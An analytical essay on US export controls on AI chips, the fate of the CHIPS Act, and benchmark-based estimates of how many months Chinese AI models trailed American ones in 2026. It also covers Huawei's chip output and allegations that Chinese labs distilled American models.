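Critics in Congress from both parties wanted more than the new rule. Maria Cantwell, the senior Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee, wrote to Lutnick the day it came out. In the committee's *Cantwell Tells Lutnick* (2026), she accused his department of resisting warnings about Megaspeed from the Treasury, State and Defense departments and of suspending its investigation after Nvidia's general counsel intervened. The Commerce and Justice departments said instead that officials inspected Megaspeed's sites in 2025 and that the Justice Department then took over the case.

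Republicans viewed the rule more favourably but were still dissatisfied with the policy. John Moolenaar, who had pressed Raimondo about loopholes in 2024, welcomed the rule for closing a gap China had used "for years" (House Select Committee on the CCP, *Commerce Rule Closes Loophole China Was Exploiting*, 2026). Tim Scott, the Republican chairman of the Senate Banking Committee, said at Huang's hearing that if advanced chips were going to China, "that door must be slammed shut" (Hendrix, *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee*, 2026). Senate bills would let Congress review chip licences, require tracking of chips and press the Netherlands and Japan to match US limits on chipmaking machines.

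The critics have the better evidence on enforcement up to November 2026, because the government had to close the remote-access gap and clarify the rule on subsidiaries. Nobody can judge yet whether the new rule will work.

### What became of the CHIPS Act

Raimondo thought investment at home mattered more than holding China back, and the Trump administration took over that part of the policy too in January 2025. By then her department had signed contracts for more than $30 billion of the CHIPS Act's $39 billion for factories, though companies were to receive most of it only as they met construction targets. In March 2025 Trump called the act "a horrible, horrible thing" and asked Congress to get rid of it.

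Congress kept the CHIPS Act, and the July 2025 budget law raised its tax credit for chip factories from 25% to 35% of the investment. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick renegotiated some of the act's grants to get better terms for the government. He also took back up to $7.4 billion from Natcast, the non-profit that Raimondo's department had chosen to run a national chip research centre.

The biggest change concerned Intel, the only American company trying to make the most advanced processors. In August 2025 the government took a stake of about 10% for $8.9 billion. It put in no new money, using $5.7 billion in unpaid CHIPS Act grants and $3.2 billion from a related programme for secure military chips. The deal gave Intel its cash sooner and released it from most of the obligations attached to its grant, so the government gave up much of its power to withhold payment if Intel didn't build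 new factories. Intel had already postponed its plant in Ohio until 2030 or later.

The act's clearest success is in Arizona. The Taiwanese company TSMC, supported by a $6.6 billion grant, began making 4-nanometre chips there in late 2024. A few years earlier, the US made no chips that advanced. In October 2025 Nvidia and TSMC showed the first wafer of Nvidia's Blackwell AI chips produced at the site. Intel also began making processors in Arizona that year using 18A, its most advanced process, but they were mainly for personal computers and servers and did not replace Nvidia's AI chips.

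Leading AI chips still come mainly from Taiwan. Nvidia's Rubin generation uses TSMC's 3-nanometre process, and TSMC does not plan to run that process in Arizona until the second half of 2027. Blackwell chips made in Arizona still needed advanced packaging, which joins the processor to its memory, and TSMC did most of that work in Taiwan. Amkor, an American company building a packaging plant in Arizona, expects to start production there in 2028.

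The factories Raimondo funded contributed little to the American lead in AI through 2026. Most of the computing power behind that lead came from chips made in Taiwan and bought with private money. This counts against her narrow claim about the CHIPS Act over these two years, but not over the decade she had in mind. If a war or blockade cut off Taiwan, even modest production in Arizona would be very valuable.

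### What a changing policy can show about controls

The reversals make it much harder to measure the controls' effect. A lab uses chips it has bought over several years, and a Chinese model released in mid-2026 could have used H800s from 2023, H20s from before the April 2025 restriction, smuggled H100s and rented Blackwells in Malaysia. A model like that coming close to the frontier would be poor evidence that strict controls fail. Any large gap would be partly due to Beijing's refusal to let companies buy the chips Washington offered.

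Comparing the periods before and after each rule change doesn't help much either. The H20 restriction lasted about three months, less time than a lab might need to plan and train a large model. When the US allowed H20 sales again, Beijing stopped most of the purchases, so the effect of looser controls went largely untested. Beijing also restricted purchases under the January 2026 rule, and the number of H200s delivered under it is unknown.

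While other parts of the policy changed, the US never allowed Nvidia to sell Blackwell or Rubin chips directly to China, so Chinese companies had to rent them abroad, smuggle them or do without. All three caused delays or added expense, which gives some support to the claim that controls slow China, though the size of the delay depends on how easily companies could rent the chips.

Washington did not consistently keep strict chip controls in place from January 2025 to December 2026. It restricted the H20 and then released it, licensed a far stronger chip, and left remote access open until a scandal forced it to respond. This record supports Raimondo's "fool's errand" claim if she meant that the US government could not sustain strict controls. It is weak evidence either way if she meant that even steady, well-enforced controls could not hold China back, because the United States did not try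 that policy.

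## How far Chinese AI trailed in 2026, and how much of that the controls explain

Washington changed its chip rules too often for anyone to isolate the effect of any one change, but researchers can measure the gap between American and Chinese models directly. They take the best Chinese model's score on a given date, find when a US model first scored as well, and count the time in between. This lag grows by a day every day and falls only when a Chinese lab releases a better model. An average over several years can therefore differ a lot from a figure for one release day, even if both are correct.

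### The main estimates

The research group Epoch AI combines results from many benchmarks into one index. On this index, every frontier model since 2023 has been American, and Chinese models have trailed by seven months on average. The lag peaked at 14 months in May 2024, when a Chinese model first beat GPT-4, and was never less than four months. These figures cover releases up to December 2025.

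The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the part of the US Commerce Department that tests AI models, runs benchmarks itself. CAISI (2026) found that DeepSeek's V4 Pro, released in April 2026, performed about as well as OpenAI's GPT-5, which was then eight months old. The table gives the percentage of tasks solved on seven of CAISI's nine tests, and its overall score.

| Test | GPT-5.5 | Claude Opus 4.6 | DeepSeek V4 Pro |
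|---|---|---|---|
| CTF-Archive-Diamond (hacking puzzles) | 71 | 46 | 32 |
| PortBench (rewriting software in another language) | 78 | 60 | 44 |
| ARC-AGI-2 (abstract puzzles) | 79 | 63 | 46 |
| SWE-bench Verified (fixing real software) | 81 | 79 | 74 |
| FrontierScience (expert-level science) | 79 | 72 | 74 |
| GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science) | 96 | 91 | 90 |
| OTIS-AIME 2025 (competition mathematics) | 100 | 92 | 97 |
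| Overall score | 1260 | 999 | 800 |

The overall score comes from item response theory, a method designed for exams. It estimates the ability of every student and the difficulty of every question together, and here the models are the students. If a model has ability θ and a task has difficulty δ, the method assumes that the odds of success are e^(θ − δ). When two models attempt the same task, δ cancels out, so the stronger model has the same advantage in odds on every task. On CAISI's scale, 400 points mean ten times the odds:

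- 1260 − 800 = 460 points
- 10^(460 ÷ 400) ≈ 14

GPT-5.5's odds of solving a task are thus about 14 times V4 Pro's. If V4 Pro has a 50% chance, GPT-5.5 has a 93% chance. The same gap can look small on an easy test. V4 Pro already succeeds 97% of the time on the mathematics test, and 14 times the odds would raise that only to 99.8%.

In June the Beijing company Z.ai, formerly called Zhipu, released GLM-5.2. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) rated it about level with GPT-5.2 from December 2025, which makes the lag six months. However, GLM-5.2 scored within about two points of V4 Pro on all seven tests that didn't involve hacking. CAISI had stopped reporting results for abstract reasoning, one of V4 Pro's weakest areas, so part of the apparent gain may come from the change of tests.

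Moonshot, another Beijing company, had the shortest lags, all in the second half of the year. Using an index from the testing firm Artificial Analysis, the machine-learning researcher Raschka (2026) found in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* that Moonshot's Kimi K3 was 95 days behind when its weights came out in July. Its successor, K3.1 Pro, matched Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1, which was 64 days old when Moonshot released K3.1 Pro's weights on 4 November. By 3 December the lag had grown to 93 days, just because another 29 days had passed. Moonshot had unveiled K3.1 Pro on 23 October, according to Franzen (2026) in *Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro flirts with open weights leadership*, and the lag on that date was 52 days.

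Some of the most quoted figures for China's AI gap with the US are percentages. Stanford's AI Index put the gap at 2.7% in March 2026 on Arena, a public leaderboard where people choose the better of two anonymous answers. Bloomberg Intelligence put it at 6% in June, down from 9% in May, according to *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026). By October it was around 3%, according to China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026).

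The 2.7% gap on Arena is close to meaningless as a percentage, because the leaderboard's scale has no natural zero. Adding 1,000 points to every score would shrink the gap to 1.6% without changing how often people prefer one model's answer to another's. The top scores were around 1,500, so the gap was about 40 points, which means people would prefer the leading US model's answer about 56% of the time.

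### Why the estimates disagree

DeepSeek's own results put V4 Pro level with US models that were about two months old, while CAISI, using a different set of tests, put it level with models about eight months old. V4 Pro did worst on tests missing from DeepSeek's report, including two whose tasks are not public. A lab can tune a model to public tests, or accidentally train it on their answers, so private tests are usually the better guide. CAISI had also committed to its tests before it saw any results.

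Still, CAISI's method has weaknesses. Nearly all of the gap comes from three tests, and outsiders cannot check two of them. Abstract reasoning counted for a fifth of the overall score, but only one of the nine tests CAISI reported, ARC-AGI-2, measured it. CAISI estimated V4 Pro's hacking result from a subset of the tasks. A single ability score is also a poor summary when a model is nearly as good as its rival in mathematics but far behind in hacking, because the measured gap then depends on how much weight each subject gets. And CAISI belongs to the department that runs the export controls, though it published its scores and its formula.

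Several estimates compare open-weight models with closed ones rather than Chinese models with American ones, though the two comparisons overlap because most leading Chinese models are open-weight. Epoch AI found that the best open-weight models trailed by an average of four months from January to May 2026. It counted a newer model as caught up unless the older one was better by a statistically significant margin. If the newer model has to score strictly higher, the lag becomes six months.

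Counting unreleased American models would lengthen every estimate of China's lag. In April 2026 Anthropic withheld its Mythos Preview model from general release because of its hacking ability. When CAISI tested the model, it scored 80% on PortBench, against 42% for GLM-5.2.

The lag also depends on the subject. Kimi K3 was close to the frontier on general tests, but *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), a joint test by the British and American institutes, found it far behind at cyberattacks. Shen (2026) reported in *China's Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows* that the model scored 32.2% at turning known software flaws into working attacks, while the top US models averaged 76.2%. In a simulated attack on a company network, Kimi K3 completed an average of 17 of 32 steps, compared with 28.5 for the best US models.

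Z.ai's next model did better. The House Committee on Homeland Security (2026), in a joint report with the Select Committee on China, cited an American developer's finding that the model could build complete attacks about as well as Mythos Preview, which was five months older. The committees concluded that Chinese models were no longer "safely six months behind" in cybersecurity, which is strong wording for a difference of one month. *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (Barry, Epoch) puts the gap at slightly more than the six months the committees rejected.

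### What Chinese labs train and run models on

DeepSeek failed in its first attempt to train a major model on Chinese chips. After R1, Chinese officials encouraged the company to use Huawei's Ascend chips, an alternative to Nvidia's, for its next model, the Financial Times reported in August 2025. Huawei sent engineers to help, but DeepSeek never completed a successful training run. It went back to Nvidia chips for training and kept the Ascends for running the finished model. Training is harder because thousands of chips have to work in step for weeks, and a single failure can hold up the rest.

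DeepSeek adapted V4 to run on both Nvidia chips and Huawei's Ascend chips, but did not disclose which it had used to train the model. In February 2026 a senior US official told Reuters that DeepSeek had trained its forthcoming model on Nvidia's Blackwell chips, which the company could not legally buy, but did not explain how the government knew. If that is true, V4 is evidence of how porous the controls were, but is little help in judging whether a Chinese lab can reach the frontier on Huawei's hardware.

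DeepSeek also had difficulty running V4. It said at the release that a shortage of high-end compute severely limited how much use of V4 Pro it could support. It expected to cut V4 Pro's price once Huawei shipped its new Ascend 950 systems in volume later in the year.

Huawei planned to make about 600,000 of its leading chip, the Ascend 910C, in 2026, roughly double its 2025 output, Bloomberg reported in September 2025. On the Bureau of Industry and Security's measure of processing performance, a 910C scores about 12,500 and an H200 about 15,800. Huawei's target can therefore be set beside the H200-class chips that Washington had licensed for China by May 2026:

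- Huawei's target: 600,000 × 12,500 = 7.5 billion
- US licences: 879,868 × 15,800 ≈ 13.9 billion

The licensed chips would have added almost twice as much computing power as a full year of 910C production, though Nvidia shipped few of them.

Export controls on chipmaking machines make it hard for Huawei to increase chip production. Its manufacturer, SMIC, cannot buy the EUV machines that print the finest patterns in one pass, so it uses an older type and exposes the same layer several times. Each extra pass takes machine time and can be misaligned, so SMIC produces fewer working chips.

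Memory may be an even tighter limit. Each 910C needs eight stacks of high-bandwidth memory, which the United States restricted in December 2024. Dylan Patel's firm, SemiAnalysis, estimated in September 2025 that China's main memory maker could produce about two million stacks in 2026. That would be enough for 250,000 chips, well under half of Huawei's target. Huawei would have to get the rest of the memory from stockpiles or from abroad.

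China has a small share of the world's AI compute, though nobody has a good current count. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* found that the United States had about 75% of the computing power in its database in March 2025 and China had about 15%. The database has patchy data on China and counts chips by location, so chips that Chinese companies rent abroad don't count toward China's share. That share may well have fallen since. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations, who supports the controls, estimated in December 2025 that Huawei's 2026 output would have about 4% of the computing power of Nvidia's, down from 5% the year before.

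### Whether the controls speed up Chinese self-sufficiency

Chinese AI companies long preferred Nvidia's chips, largely because their engineers knew Nvidia's software. A company that can't buy them has to make Huawei's Ascend chips work instead, so it finds bugs for Huawei and its purchases help fund the next chip. Nvidia's Jensen Huang has repeatedly argued that the controls are in this way building the competitor that will make them useless. The controls on chipmaking machines may have a similar effect. Reuters reported in December 2025 that a Chinese team had built a prototype EUV machine, which had yet to make a working chip. The government wanted it to make working chips by 2028, but people close to the project thought 2030 was more realistic.

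The usual reply is that Chinese output still falls far short of demand. American companies had applied to sell China more than 3.4 million H200-class chips by May 2026, over five times Huawei's target for the 910C. More customers do not raise a manufacturer's production this year if it can already sell everything it makes. They can raise later production by funding new factories, but those factories need the machines that the controls restrict. Even without the controls, Beijing's pressure on companies to avoid Nvidia would probably have given Huawei a protected market.

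The chip controls help Huawei by giving it customers, while the machine controls limit what it can make for them. Through 2026 the limit on production mattered more, but this could change quickly if China mastered EUV lithography.

### Training on American models' outputs

Chinese labs may also be keeping up by distilling American models, which means asking them large numbers of questions and training their own models on the answers. Distillation is standard within a company, but American labs forbid competitors to use it on their models.

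The most detailed allegations come from Anthropic. According to SCSP's *China's Adversarial AI Distillation of US Frontier Models*, a think-tank report from October 2026, Anthropic attributed at least 44.8 million exchanges with its Claude models, through about 49,000 fraudulent accounts, to four Chinese companies:

- Alibaba: over 28.8 million
- MiniMax: over 13 million
- Moonshot: over 3.4 million
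- DeepSeek: over 150,000

Nobody outside Anthropic has verified these counts, which cover different periods. The House committees went further and concluded that "much of the PRC's apparent progress" rests on capabilities extracted from American models. They said federal investigations had found major Chinese developers using proxy networks and false accounts.

DeepSeek has denied part of this. During Nature's peer review of the R1 paper, DeepSeek's researchers said that R1 had not learned from reasoning examples generated by OpenAI's models, though its base model had probably absorbed AI-written text from the web. In *US and Chinese AI labs are quietly building on each other's models*, Hsiao (2026) reports a different reply, that the borrowing goes both ways because prominent American developers build products on Chinese open models. That is true, but Chinese labs publish those models for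 others to use, whereas Anthropic is complaining about deception to get around a ban.

The allegations do not show how much the Chinese models gained. SCSP acknowledges that benchmark scores cannot separate copying from Chinese engineering. DeepSeek accounts for about 0.3% of the alleged exchanges, and Z.ai, which made the best open-weight model of June 2026, is not on the list. Either company may have copied without being caught, or copied from someone else. But if distillation explained most of China's progress, one would expect the firms with the most alleged copying to be consistently the closest to the frontier, and they were not.

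### What explains the lag

Chinese labs trailed the public frontier by about two to eight months throughout 2026, and the lag did not grow the longer the controls were in place. That is strong evidence that the controls, as enforced, could not stop China. It is harder to tell whether they slowed it, because a follower would trail by some months even with all the chips it wanted. A follower can save time by reading the leader's papers and skipping the experiments that failed, but a lab that relies on copying will always be somewhat behind because it cannot distil a model that does not yet exist.

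Export controls did not deprive Amazon of chips, so it offers a rough comparison. Its Ergo model, the best American open-weight model in Raschka's figures, was 177 days behind the frontier on 3 December, almost twice as far as K3.1 Pro. Amazon may have put less effort into Ergo than Moonshot put into Kimi, but the example shows that a developer can fall several months behind without a chip shortage.

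If the United States has several times China's computing power but leads by only a few months, then either extra compute improves models less than people assume or Chinese labs have ways around the shortage. Their workarounds include renting chips, smuggling them, and distilling American models. In *"How many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question*, tilmanr and Schaeffer (2026) therefore divide China's capabilities into a homegrown part and a part derived from the United States. They argue that policymakers should ask how the gap would change if American labs slowed down. The current lag can't answer that, because Chinese labs that depend on American models would slow down too.

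The best evidence that the controls slow China comes from Chinese companies. DeepSeek could not serve V4 Pro to everyone who wanted it, and the minutes of its 2026 investor meeting attribute China's whole shortfall in AI to computing power. The lag compares only the best model from each country, so it barely reflects such shortages. A lab with few chips may still train one excellent model, but it will run fewer experiments, serve fewer customers and operate fewer AI agents at once. The controls have probably limited how much AI China can use more than how good its best model is. They probably lengthen the lag too, but no available evidence shows by how many months.
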